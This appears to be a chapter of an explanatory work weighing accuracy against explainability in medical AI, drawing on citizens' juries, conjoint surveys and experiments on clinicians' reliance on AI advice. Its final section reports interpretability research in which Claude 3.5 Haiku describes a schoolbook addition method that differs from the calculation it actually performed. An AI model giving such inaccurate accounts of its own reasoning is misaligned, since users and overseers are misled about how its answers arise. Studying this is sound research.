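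Openness therefore probably helped people argue against the grading formula, although the visible downgrades were enough to start the argument. Openness could have made more difference to the sepsis model, whose errors were hidden from the people they affected. Publishing the model's weights might have led someone to question the use of antibiotics as a predictor. Publishing each hospital's count of missed cases would have been more useful, and hospitals could have done that without Epic revealing its formula.

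## What people choose when accuracy and explanation conflict

Nobody asked English pupils in advance what kind of formula they would accept, and few hospital patients knew that a sepsis model was scoring them. Researchers have since asked members of the public, patients and clinicians to choose between accuracy and explanation. In some studies people readily give up explanations for accuracy, and in others they rank explanations well ahead. Much of this apparent conflict comes from how researchers ask the question.

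### Two citizens' juries

In February 2019, 36 members of the British public spent five days considering whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if that makes the decisions less accurate. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes the two citizens' juries, one in Manchester and one in Coventry. The jurors, who had no special knowledge of the subject, listened to expert witnesses, questioned them, discussed the evidence and voted. The organisers chose jurors who roughly matched the English population, including in their attitudes to AI. Before the juries met, 23 of the 36 were uncomfortable with automated systems making more decisions without human intervention.

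The jurors had three systems to choose from:

| System | Accuracy | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A: expert system | below human experts | full |
| B: random forest | equal to human experts | partial (which factors matter, but not how) |
| C: deep learning | above human experts | none |

System A was the same kind of program as MYCIN, although MYCIN had matched the specialists in its blinded test. The jurors voted on four uses: diagnosing strokes, matching donor kidneys to patients, recruiting staff, and making a criminal justice decision that depended partly on whether an offender was likely to reoffend.

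| Scenario | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 0 | 5 (14%) | 31 (86%) |
| Kidney transplant | 1 (3%) | 2 (6%) | 33 (92%) |
| Recruitment | 7 (19%) | 20 (56%) | 9 (25%) |
| Criminal justice | 15 (42%) | 13 (36%) | 8 (22%) |

In the kidney scenario, 13 jurors thought it at least fairly important for the patient to receive an explanation, but 33 voted for system C, which gave none. At least ten jurors must therefore have wanted an explanation but chosen accuracy over it.

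Jurors thought accurate stroke diagnosis would save lives, and one pointed out that most stroke patients don't ask how doctors made the diagnosis. For transplants, they worried about wasting a kidney on a patient whose body would reject it. One group compared a patient matched with a kidney to a lottery winner, who doesn't need to know the order in which the balls were drawn.

Jurors saw more use for explanations in the other two scenarios. A rejected job applicant could improve the next application, and an offender could learn what to work on. Jurors were also less impressed by accuracy in these scenarios. They doubted that a job has one best candidate, and one juror thought accuracy mattered less in criminal justice because the data were "so subjective anyway".

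The jurors seem to have cared most about explanations when the person affected could act on them and when it was unclear what a correct decision would be. The juries did not consider schools, but by this reasoning England's 2020 exam grades look more like recruitment than stroke diagnosis. The exams were cancelled, so nobody could check a calculated grade against a real result, and a pupil who had lost a university place had good reason to want an explanation.

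The medical scenarios had different kinds of witnesses from the others, which weakens the comparison between medicine and the other fields. The medical witnesses included a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity. In the other scenarios, jurors heard from people who would use the system, such as recruitment staff, but not from a rejected applicant or an offender. The juries were also small, and their votes could differ sharply. On recruitment, Manchester's 18 jurors split evenly among the three systems, while 14 of Coventry's 18 chose system B.

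The organisers set the accuracy levels to give jurors a clear choice, not necessarily to match real systems. Rudin would object that an interpretable system need not be the least accurate one, and van der Veer and colleagues accept that relatively simple models sometimes do just as well. We can learn from the votes what these jurors would give up if they had to, but not how often a hospital has to make that choice.

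### Valuing an explanation and giving it up

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. In the first, people read about 20 uses of AI and rated how important it was for each to be explainable "even if it performs accurately". On a scale from 1 to 5, the median rating was 5 for reviewing parole and 2 for organising pictures. Representative samples in the two countries later gave average ratings of about 3.7, a little above "moderately important".

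People also rated explanations as more important when a decision had higher stakes or allocated something scarce. For example, they cared more about an explanation for who gets a vaccine when vaccines were in short supply. They rated explanations as only slightly less important for an AI that was right 90 percent of the time than for one that was right 60 percent.

Unlike the earlier questions, two further studies required people to trade accuracy against explainability. They positioned a slider between a "completely accurate" AI that was "not at all explainable" and a "completely explainable" one that was "not at all accurate". On average they favoured accuracy, and they did so more strongly when the stakes were high or the resource was scarce, the same situations in which people had rated explanations most important.

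That combination can be consistent, because higher stakes can make both explanation and accuracy matter more while raising the importance of accuracy further. A rating of explanation alone doesn't measure how much more accuracy matters.

The stakes also had a tiny effect in the largest study, in which each of 1,344 Americans saw only one combination of stakes and scarcity. The average answers of the high-stakes and low-stakes groups differed by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely answers are spread). If we picked one answer at random from each group, the high-stakes answer would favour accuracy more strongly only about 52 percent of the time. For scarcity, the difference was 0.03 standard deviations. In the earlier slider study, where each person saw all four combinations and could compare them, the effects were still small, at about 0.12 and 0.09.

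Even the general preference for accuracy was mild. The published statistics imply that the average answer in the largest study was about 0.23 standard deviations from the middle of the slider. The juries' medical votes were far more lopsided, even though the slider gave people an obvious reason to choose accuracy, since its other end represented an AI that was not accurate at all. Nussberger and colleagues also admit that their definition of accuracy emphasised mistakes, which may have made it more attractive. But the slider let people keep some of each quality, and most of the decisions were non-medical ones, such as hiring staff and giving out standby seats on flights.

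Nussberger and colleagues worry that such preferences could lead to "intellectual debt", the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain's term for answers that people gain without understanding them. A drug that works for unknown reasons may have dangerous side effects when a patient combines it with another drug, and opaque AI systems could interact in similarly unexpected ways. If people accept opacity most readily when the stakes are high, they accept it where such interactions could do the most harm.

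Officials can also use an algorithm's supposed opacity as an excuse. When a scheme for allocating Covid-19 vaccines put administrators ahead of frontline health workers, those responsible blamed a "very complex algorithm". The algorithm was a fairly simple formula that people had written by hand.

### How a conjoint survey works

Most patients, if asked, would probably say they want an accurate system, an explanation and a doctor in the room. In a conjoint survey, they must choose between packages with different combinations of features. Researchers then work out from many such choices how much each feature matters to patients.

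In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) asked 3,000 American adults to imagine having a rash that could be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies. A booth at a medical facility photographs the rash, and an AI gives an initial diagnosis. Respondents read descriptions of two such visits and picked the one they would prefer. In one pair, the first visit had a clinician present and an AI that was better than a specialist but not FDA-approved. The second visit had no clinician, and its AI was FDA-approved but only about as good as a general practitioner.

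Each person judged six pairs, so the survey covered 36,000 imaginary visits. Because the features varied at random, the researchers could compare how often people chose visits with and without a clinician, for example, and treat the difference as the effect of having a clinician, averaged over the other features.

| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Change in the chance of choosing it |
|---|---|---|
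| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +32.5 points |
| AI about as good as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +24.8 points |
| AI about as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | +19.1 points |
| Clinician present | no clinician | +18.4 points |
| AI trained on representative data | no information about the data | +11.9 points |
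| FDA approval | no approval | +11.1 points |
| Certification by the Mayo Clinic | no certification | +11.1 points |
| Certification by the local hospital | no certification | +7.8 points |

When respondents explained their first choice in their own words, they also mentioned the AI's performance most often, followed by the presence of a clinician.

The survey did not include explanation as a feature, so it cannot show that Americans prefer accuracy to explanations. It does show that people are more willing to choose an AI system with several features that a black box can have, such as a good record and a regulator's approval. This supports the accuracy view, at least as a prediction about what people say they would accept.

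The respondents did not always value the most useful evidence. Local certification had the smallest effect of any feature that made a difference, even though a program's accuracy can vary widely between hospitals, as the sepsis model's did.

### Why Danes put explanation ahead of performance

A Danish conjoint survey appears to show the opposite. In *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Ploug, Sundby and colleagues (2021) gave 1,027 adults 12 choices, each between three medical AI systems, with the option of rejecting all three. Whether a physician was responsible for the final decision mattered most, with 46.8 percent of the total weight. Explanation came second with 27.3 percent, and testing for discrimination third with 14.8 percent. Performance received 6.6 percent.

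These percentages depend on the options the researchers offered. The researchers used people's answers to estimate a score for each version, or level, of a feature. A high score means the level made people more likely to choose a system. A feature's importance depends on the difference between its highest and lowest scores.

| Feature | Best level | Worst level | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | physician (+1.900) | AI system (−1.900) | 3.800 |
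| Explanation | as explainable as a physician's decision (+1.106) | none (−0.836) | 1.942 |
| Discrimination | tested for it (+0.602) | not tested (−0.602) | 1.204 |
| Performance | significantly better than a physician (+0.267) | equal to a physician (−0.319) | 0.586 |
| Diagnosis or treatment planning | diagnosis (+0.123) | treatment planning (−0.123) | 0.246 |
| Severity of disease | less severe only (+0.060) | any severity (−0.060) | 0.120 |

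The distances add up to 7.898. Explanation accounts for 1.942 of this, or 25 percent, and performance for 0.586, or 7 percent. (The published percentages are slightly different, probably because the researchers calculated importance for each respondent before averaging.)

The worst AI in the survey performed as well as a physician. Suppose the survey had also included an AI that performed much worse than a physician, with an invented score of −2.0. The distance for performance would grow to 2.267 and the total to 9.579. Performance would then account for 24 percent of the total and explanation for 20 percent, even though nobody's opinion of explanations had changed.

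Ploug and colleagues acknowledge that they left out systems that perform worse than a trained professional, because they expected hospitals not to introduce them. That was optimistic, given how widely American hospitals had adopted Epic's sepsis alert. The Danish ranking may be a poor guide for patients who cannot assume that somebody has checked the system's performance.

The American survey allows a similar check with real answers. Some of the AIs it offered were worse than a general practitioner, and respondents' avoidance of them accounts for 19.1 of the 32.5 points that performance added. Moving from an AI as good as a general practitioner to one better than a specialist added the other 13.4 points, less than the 18.4 points for having a clinician present. If Bracic and colleagues had left out the worst AIs, as the Danish researchers did, performance would have come second.

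The range of levels does not explain everything, though. The Danish scores can also be used to estimate how people would have voted on something like the juries' systems B and C. In the standard formula for such surveys, a person choosing between two systems with total scores *u* and *v* picks the first with this probability:

1 / (1 + e^(v − u))

An AI that equals a physician but is less explainable scores −0.319 − 0.270 = −0.589. An AI that is significantly better than a physician but unexplained scores 0.267 − 0.836 = −0.569. If the two are otherwise alike, the formula predicts an almost even split. In the stroke scenario, the juries chose system C over system B by 31 votes to 5.

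If the first AI gave explanations as good as a physician's, its score would rise to 0.787, and about 80 percent of people would be expected to choose it over the better but unexplained system. The juries did not have this option because their fully explained system was worse than human experts.

The Danish respondents did value explanations more than the British jurors, but the difference is smaller than the headline figures suggest. The jurors also had five days and expert witnesses, while the Danes answered an online questionnaire after a short introduction, which described AI as quite good at diagnosis but sometimes wrong or unfair to patients, and said it could be difficult to explain. Most people know what a physician's explanation is like, but "significantly better than a physician" is vague.

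### What patients and clinicians say they want

Dermatology patients in one survey also put explanation first. Hekler and Buettner (2026), in *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*, report that explainability had 26.6 percent of the weight in the patients' choices and diagnostic accuracy 20.6 percent. The gap was wider among patients who had used AI before, at 29.5 against 16.0 percent, which suggests that the demand for explanations does not fade as people get used to the technology. In the survey, 41.6 percent of patients said they would not rely on an AI if neither they nor their clinician could trace how it reached its decision.

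This is better evidence for the openness view than a survey that asks only about explanations, because accuracy was among the competing features. But the six-point lead, like the Danish ranking, could depend on how bad the least accurate system was. Hekler and Buettner contrast their results with those of the British juries and conclude that patients' preferences depend heavily on context. That context probably includes how researchers pose the choice.

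Hekler and Buettner also describe a study in which 57.8 percent of participants were uncomfortable with an unexplainable AI that was more than 98 percent accurate. They present it as evidence that patients want explanations even at the expense of accuracy. But discomfort rose to 76.6 percent when the unexplainable AI was only 90 percent accurate. Since the AI was equally unexplainable in both cases, the difference of almost 19 points shows how much accuracy mattered to people. To measure how much the missing explanation mattered, the researchers would have had to compare the AI with an explainable one of the same accuracy.

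Clinicians tend to strongly favour explanations when they aren't asked what they would give up for them. Physicians ranked explanation first in the 1981 survey, and in a later survey of 170 physicians, cited by van der Veer and colleagues, 88 percent preferred explainable AI. Neither survey included that question. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, 79 percent of respondents agreed that understanding how an AI produces its output increases trust.

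The ranking can change when clinicians compare explanation with other grounds for trust. In *Towards HCXAI*, Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez interviewed six health professionals and gave 41 a questionnaire. The professionals ranked clinical validation and algorithmic bias above explainability as influences on their trust, but they still consistently wanted explanations. The study is small, but it suggests that clinicians may want explanations even when they don't need them to trust a system. For instance, an explanation can help a doctor who already trusts the system decide what to do for a particular patient.

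Experts outside medicine can have similar priorities. Ploug and colleagues cite a survey in which industry experts chose between AI systems for aircraft turbine maintenance. Performance had 61 percent of the weight in their choices and explainability had 20 percent.

### A doctor in charge

Many respondents cared most about the clinician's role, which neither side of the debate emphasises. In Denmark, a physician's responsibility for the decision mattered more than explanation and performance combined. In the American survey, having a clinician present mattered more than any single form of approval or certification. Schaffernak (2026) reports experiments in which people read short descriptions of medical consultations. The use of AI seemed more acceptable to them when it helped the physician with analysis instead of recommending a decision, or when the physician visibly remained independent.

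Doctors can provide some of what people want from an explanation. The jurors who chose the unexplained kidney system still thought that doctors should deliver the decision and answer patients' questions. They also wanted to know who would be responsible if an AI made a fatal mistake. A physician can settle that by accepting responsibility, but neither a list of the factors behind a prediction nor a high AUC shows who is responsible.

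Bracic and colleagues note that people's strong wish for a clinician limits how far AI can extend care to places with too few doctors. The American survey's rash-diagnosing booth would be most useful in those places, but people there would have to accept it without a doctor. A clinician's presence also does not guarantee useful oversight, because clinicians have limited ability to check an AI's performance.

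### Hypothetical patients

The participants in these studies were not affected by their choices, since the American respondents did not have the rash and the jurors were not waiting for a kidney transplant. Real patients are seldom offered such a choice or given the information the respondents used. Bracic and colleagues point out that hospitals rarely tell patients about an AI system's performance, training data or approval.

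The surveys also removed one of the main reasons for wanting an explanation. When researchers told jurors that system C was more accurate than human experts, the jurors could treat that as a fact. A hospital choosing a real product has only the manufacturer's figures and any tests done by others. An explanation might give the hospital a reason to doubt those figures, as one might have with Epic's sepsis model. Someone could therefore sensibly choose the accurate black box in a survey and still ask for an explanation of a real system.

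People may also react differently when they receive actual advice. Nussberger and colleagues cite a study in which people who found a joke-recommending AI opaque avoided relying on it, even though they knew it outperformed humans.

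## What explanations do to clinicians' decisions

Clinicians often say in surveys that explanations would make them trust AI more. Researchers test whether explanations also improve clinicians' decisions by giving them an AI's answer with and without an explanation. In several careful experiments, seeing the answer made a large difference to decisions, and adding an explanation changed them only a little more. So far, explanations have also done little to help clinicians notice when the AI is wrong.

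### Appropriate reliance in 100 cases

Suppose a clinician and an AI program each decide whether 100 patients have pneumonia. The program is right 90 times and the clinician 80 times. If their mistakes are unrelated, we would expect these results:

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Clinician wrong | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The clinician and the program disagree about 26 patients. The program is right about 18 of them and the clinician about 8. A clinician who always defers to the program scores 90, and one who never does scores 80. A clinician whose reliance was perfectly appropriate would defer only in the 18 cases where the program is right, and would score 98.

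Without an explanation, the clinician might defer to the program in half of the disagreements of each kind and score 72 + 9 + 4 = 85. An explanation that persuades the clinician to defer every time would raise the score to 90, but the hospital could get the same result by telling staff to follow the program.

To get more than 90 cases right, the clinician has to override the program more often when it is wrong than when it is right. Overriding it in 6 of the 8 cases and, mistakenly, in 2 of the 18 would give 90 + 6 − 2 = 94. Explanations can help with this only if the clinician notices a difference between those for the program's 10 errors and those for its 90 correct answers. If all 100 explanations look equally convincing, they can change how often the clinician follows the program, but they can't help the clinician choose when to follow it.

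### Estimating the age of a fetus

In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues asked nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar to estimate gestational age (how far a pregnancy has progressed) from ultrasound images of the fetus's head. Sonographers normally measure the head and compare it with a growth chart, but in this study they had to judge by eye, which they aren't trained to do.

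The clinicians went through 65 images three times, at least a day apart. The first time they worked alone, the second time they saw a neural network's estimate, given as a range of about two weeks, and the third time they saw the estimate with an explanation.

The network was adapted from ProtoPNet, which Rudin's colleagues used to identify birds. It had 65 prototypes, which were parts of training images, and similarity to each one counted for or against particular age ranges. The clinicians saw the most important prototypes beside the new image, with the matching regions highlighted. The explanation was, in effect, that this fetus looked like, for example, a 30-week fetus in the training data.

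Nobody could take in 65 comparisons for every image, so the researchers removed the weaker links between prototypes and ages. Four prototypes then accounted for, on average, 80 percent of the network's reasoning, up from 42 percent. The explanations were therefore more faithful than most, though still incomplete.

| | Average error | Confidence (1 to 5) | Answers within the network's range |
|---|---|---|---|
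| Clinician alone | 23.5 days | 3.18 | 35% |
| With the network's estimate | 15.7 days | 3.33 | 70% |
| With estimate and explanation | 14.3 days | 3.39 | 73% |

The network's estimates reduced the clinicians' average error by about a third. The explanations reduced it by another 1.4 days, which could easily be chance, though with ten participants the study could also have missed a real benefit of that size. Everyone saw the explanations last, so practice may have produced some of the gain. The network's own average error was only 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better on average by copying its estimates.

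Their confidence rose slightly at each stage, but the explanations had no significant effect on trust. If anything, trust fell, as average agreement with "I distrust the algorithm" rose from 2.5 to 3.1 on a five-point scale.

The researchers measured reliance by how far clinicians moved from their first estimate towards the network's. A sonographer who first estimates 20 weeks, sees the network's estimate of 24, and settles on 23 has moved three-quarters of the way and scores 0.75. The average score was 0.65 without explanations and 0.71 with them, again not a significant difference.

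Measuring *appropriate* reliance is harder, because an estimate of age is rarely exactly right. Nicolson and colleagues counted reliance as appropriate if a clinician moved towards the network's estimate when it was closer to the truth than their own first estimate, or did not move towards it when it was further away. Clinicians did this for 65.8 percent of images without explanations and 69.2 percent with them, which was not a significant change either. This definition can count an improvement as over-reliance, for example when the true age is 22 weeks, the clinician first says 20, the network says 25 and the clinician moves to 21.

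Individual results varied widely around the averages. Six clinicians made smaller errors with explanations than without, and four made larger ones. The changes ranged from a 7.1-day reduction in error to a 4.6-day increase.

After seeing explanations, one clinician went from agreeing with the network on 49 percent of images to agreeing on 98 percent, and improved by 7.1 days. Another went from 97 to 69 percent and got worse by 4.4 days, commenting that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". The network was usually much more accurate than the clinicians, so almost any clinician's accuracy would rise or fall with how often they followed it. Neither result shows that explanations helped a clinician tell the network's good estimates from its bad ones.

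A third clinician wrote that proof of the algorithm's accuracy was "as much explanation as I need to use it confidently". Nothing the researchers asked about beforehand, including experience and opinions of AI, predicted who would benefit from explanations. But clinicians who said afterwards that the explanations had helped tended to be the ones who improved.

### When the AI is biased

The network in that study was good. An earlier study, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a bad one. The researchers gave 457 American hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of patients who were struggling to breathe, with test results and a chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic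 lung disease.

Every clinician saw some cases without AI, three cases with a reasonably accurate model, and three cases with a model the researchers had deliberately biased. A random half of the clinicians also saw heat maps showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model. Each accuracy with AI in the table is the clinicians' accuracy without AI plus the reported change.

| | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
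|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | – |
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11 percentage points, and the heat maps recovered only about 2 of those points. The 95 percent confidence interval for that recovery runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the heat maps may have done nothing. Even at the top of the range, clinicians would have been about four points less accurate than without AI.

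The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted signs such as low bone density, which have nothing to do with pneumonia. So the explanations for the bad advice did look different, as the 100-case example requires, but clinicians did not act on the difference. A clinician has to infer from a bright patch over a bone that the model is judging patients by their age.

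Each clinician saw the biased model only three times. Someone who used it for months might learn to distrust it, though later research gives some reason to doubt this. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, asked 105 physicians to treat 60 imaginary patients, half of whom an AI had labelled as highly sensitive to a drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70 percent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 percent without it. The physicians learned each patient's outcome immediately, but they generally went on trusting the labels.

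The physicians' own treatment decisions could make the labels look right. A physician who treated 20 of the 30 "sensitive" patients and 10 of the other 30 would see about 16 recoveries in the first group and 11 in the second. The physician would have to compare the treated patients in one group with the treated patients in the other to discover the mistake. In a second experiment, the drug had no effect, and the physicians did not notice that either.

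Clinicians can also be suspicious of bad advice and still follow it. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, gave 59 nurses and 9 physicians a series of 21 recommendations, of which 11 were deliberately wrong. The clinicians trusted the wrong ones less, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, but accepted half of them. They also rejected about 16 percent of the correct ones, counting some missing answers as rejections. These rates may not apply to real wards, because a hospital would not knowingly buy a program that is wrong about half the time. But the result shows how a study that measures only trust can miss dangerous reliance on bad advice.

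### Where explanations seem to help

Reviews of the research are more favourable. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, found 53 studies of explanations or displays of the AI's uncertainty. In 38 of them, these features made the AI easier to interpret or improved diagnosis. In 22, some explanations added to clinicians' mental effort or led them to rely on the AI too much. Some studies found both.

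*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Of the 34 that directly measured effects on decisions, 23 reported an improvement. But most of the evidence is weak. About two-thirds of the studies had ten or fewer clinicians, and the reviewers considered only eight studies to have a low risk of bias.

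Some of the reported improvements also come from the AI's answer rather than the explanation. In one study that the review counts as positive, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5 percent accuracy on their own, 87.7 percent with an AI's prediction and 88.5 percent when the researchers added a heat map. The heat map accounted for less than one point of the six-point gain, and its effect was not statistically significant.

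Testing only correct advice can also make explanations look better. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, explanations made diagnoses more accurate, but all the AI's advice was correct. Anything that persuaded people to follow the AI would have raised their scores, even an explanation unrelated to how the AI worked. According to the study's limitations section, wrong advice could have a different effect.

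Only six studies in Ud Din and colleagues' review directly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from the AI's mistakes. Two found that they did, two found that they had the opposite effect, and the other two found mixed results or no effect. In one of the negative studies, clinicians accepted 86 percent of the answers the researchers knew were wrong. In the other, a study of breast cancer diagnosis with 28 clinicians, more detailed explanations led to less accurate diagnoses.

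Both successful studies used explanations designed to discourage automatic agreement. One used what its researchers call "frictional" AI, which deliberately makes its advice harder to accept, and the other gave contrasting explanations that presented both sides. One of the two also raised diagnostic accuracy from 78.8 to 80.9 percent by showing clinicians examples. The gain was modest, but these designs target automatic agreement more directly than an ordinary heat map does.

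Results from working hospitals are rarer still. When researchers gave 45 emergency physicians an accurate AI with heat maps during real shifts, the physicians did not change their diagnoses. An explanation cannot improve a decision that the clinician has already made and sees no reason to reconsider.

### False reassurance about a single patient

In the *Lancet Digital Health* in 2021, Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam warned that explanations add a second source of error. They accept that explanations can help people understand how a model behaves in general, but they do not accept that current methods can justify its answer about one patient. As Cinà and colleagues summarise the argument, users often cannot tell whether an explanation makes sense for a particular case, so they rely on unsupported intuition.

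A doctor who sees a faint shadow in the highlighted part of a lung, for example, may assume that the program used it too and become surer of the diagnosis. But the program may have responded to a feeding tube in the same place, as in the kidney example. The doctor has checked only their own reasoning but feels that they have checked the program's.

Heat maps can also be wrong. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* describes a comparison in which the maps consistently located disease on X-rays less well than radiologists did. Nicolson and colleagues cite evidence that many heat-map methods produce pictures that do not depend on the model they are supposed to explain. Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’* quotes another group of critics, who call the result "ersatz understanding" because users wrongly believe they understand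 the model better.

Ghassemi and colleagues would rather see "rigorous internal and external validation" (quoted by Nicolson and colleagues). This is close to London's position but doesn't depend on the comparison with drugs. Someone who thinks doctors should understand their tools could still accept that today's explanations don't provide that understanding.

Cinà and colleagues reply that misuse of explanations is a reason to train people. Many researchers misunderstand p-values, but few conclude that science should give up significance tests. Doctors are also used to weighing conflicting evidence, such as a scan that may show an infection and blood tests that show no sign of one. An explanation can be another piece of evidence to weigh. If it shows that the program treated a laboratory result as harmless and the doctor finds that result worrying, the doctor has a specific reason to doubt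 the prediction.

That example meets the requirement from the 100 cases because the explanation exposes a likely error, and it works because a laboratory result means something to a doctor by itself. The experiments by Jabbour's and Nicolson's teams used images, so they are weak evidence about programs that read medical records. But Nicolson and colleagues also cite a discouraging study from outside imaging, on choosing antidepressants, in which explanations of the AI's incorrect predictions made clinicians' treatment decisions worse.

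### Explanations for auditors

The two sides disagree less about using explanations to examine a model before and during use. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, a report on a talk Ghassemi gave in 2020, describes her as wanting "aggressive audits" for bias, in which transparency would be valuable. Cinà and colleagues add that doctors can report odd explanations, and that these reports may reveal a fault affecting many patients.

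An auditor can compare heat maps from many patients, while a doctor at the bedside is judging one. A bright patch over a bone in a single heat map looks like a glitch. If the same patch appears in most patients over 80 who receive a high pneumonia score, the auditor has found a pattern and can test the model separately on younger and older patients. The auditor also has time for such tests, and can delay the program's release without leaving a patient waiting for treatment.

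*Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, published in 2025, suggests that developers sort a model's predictions into correct and incorrect ones, list the features that contributed most to each, and compare how often those features appear and what values they take between the two groups. If the model's false alarms mostly involve one unusual blood result, the developers know to examine how the model uses that result.

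According to the checklist, the main features behind correct and incorrect predictions may overlap. When they do, even comparing thousands of predictions does not clearly separate the correct ones from the incorrect ones, so a doctor is unlikely to recognise an error from one patient's explanation. Auditors can't rely on explanations alone either. Nicolson and colleagues cite research in which explanations failed to reveal that a model had learned a misleading pattern.

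### Performance on similar cases

Ghassemi also argued in the talk that doctors need to know when a model is likely to be wrong. Developers can estimate this by checking how often it has been wrong for different kinds of patient, without explaining how the model works.

Suppose the program from the 100 cases is right for 76 of 80 patients with healthy hearts but only 14 of 20 with heart failure, which still makes 90 out of 100. The clinician is right for 80 percent of the patients in each group. A clinician who follows the program for the first group and ignores it for the second would be right 76 + 16 = 92 times, more often than the program or the clinician alone. This improvement doesn't require anyone to look inside the program.

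Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, studied 225 people classifying reviews, satellite images and birds. Describing how well the AI did on particular groups of cases could make people more accurate when they worked with it.

Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, compared several kinds of information about an AI's performance. They had 272 members of the public read short descriptions of Californians and guess whether each earned more than $80,000. The AI was right 80 percent of the time. To find out where it went wrong, the researchers trained a decision tree to group people by whether the AI had classified them correctly. One set of participants could see, for instance, that the AI had classified 82.5 percent of similar people correctly.

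| What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI's answer | 79.0% |
| Answer and overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Answer and its accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |
| Answer and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. Knowing the overall accuracy may not have helped because it was the same for every case, so participants couldn't use it to decide which of the AI's answers to accept. But the 1.9-point gap between the overall-accuracy and similar-people groups could be due to chance, and the AI's own confidence score, which is simpler to produce, worked at least as well. Both groups only narrowly beat the 80 percent they would have scored by copying the AI.

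Extra information of this kind can also mislead people. The AI was wrong about 8 of the 40 people in the main task, and the researchers had selected the cases so that the similar-people figure was low for four of these errors and misleadingly high for the other four. Compared with participants who saw only the AI's answer, those who saw a low figure had about 45 percent lower odds of following the wrong answer, while those who saw a misleadingly high figure had about 88 percent higher odds.

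*Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), by some of the same researchers, recommends the method for physicians and describes it as especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. The original results don't support that. In those cases, participants who saw the similar-people figure followed the AI more often than those who saw only its answer, and slightly but not significantly less often than those who saw confidence scores.

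The method still has a practical advantage, because hospitals can calculate such figures from their own records even if the supplier keeps the program secret. But they need enough similar patients. If a program was right about 7 of 10 earlier patients with a rare condition, its true accuracy for that condition could plausibly be anywhere from about 35 to 93 percent, a range too wide to help a doctor decide whether to follow it.

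## Whether language models can explain their own answers

A doctor looking at a heat map has to guess why the program marked part of a scan. Language models, the neural networks behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are trained on text and answer in words, so a user can ask one for its reasons. The reply is usually clear and often convincing, but it can describe a calculation the model never performed.

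*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by Anthropic, where the researchers work. When the model added 36 and 59, one set of calculations produced a rough total, near 92. Another used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the answer ends in 5. The only number close to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which was the model's answer.

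When the researchers asked the model how it had reached its answer, its reply described the method taught in school, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and then add the tens. Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because training shaped the model's internal calculations until they produced correct sums, while the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written.

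### How researchers traced the sum

A language model passes text through many layers of artificial neurons. Single neurons are usually hard to interpret because each one tends to take part in many unrelated tasks. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a more readable set of components, 30 million "features", to reproduce what the neurons do. Only a few features are active at any moment. The researchers work out what a feature represents by looking at the text that activates it. Some features respond to Texas, for example, and one responds to sums in which one number ends in 6 and the other in 9.

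For a single prompt, the researchers calculate how strongly the active features influenced one another and the answer. They discard the weak links and group features with similar meanings, which leaves a diagram of steps. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the diagram led from Dallas to Texas to Austin.

The diagram describes the replacement model, so the researchers had to test it on the original model. They suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, and the model's answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model used the intermediate step.

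They also tried a simple medical case, a woman 30 weeks pregnant with abdominal pain and high blood pressure. When asked for one more symptom to check, the model suggested visual disturbances and gave preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, as the reason. The researchers' tracing showed active preeclampsia features, even though the word wasn't in the prompt. When they suppressed these features, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, a symptom of the gallbladder and bile duct disorders it had also represented. In this case the stated reason matched the trace. In another case, about a man with swollen ankles, the researchers couldn't tell from the diagram whether the model was weighing two diagnoses against each other.

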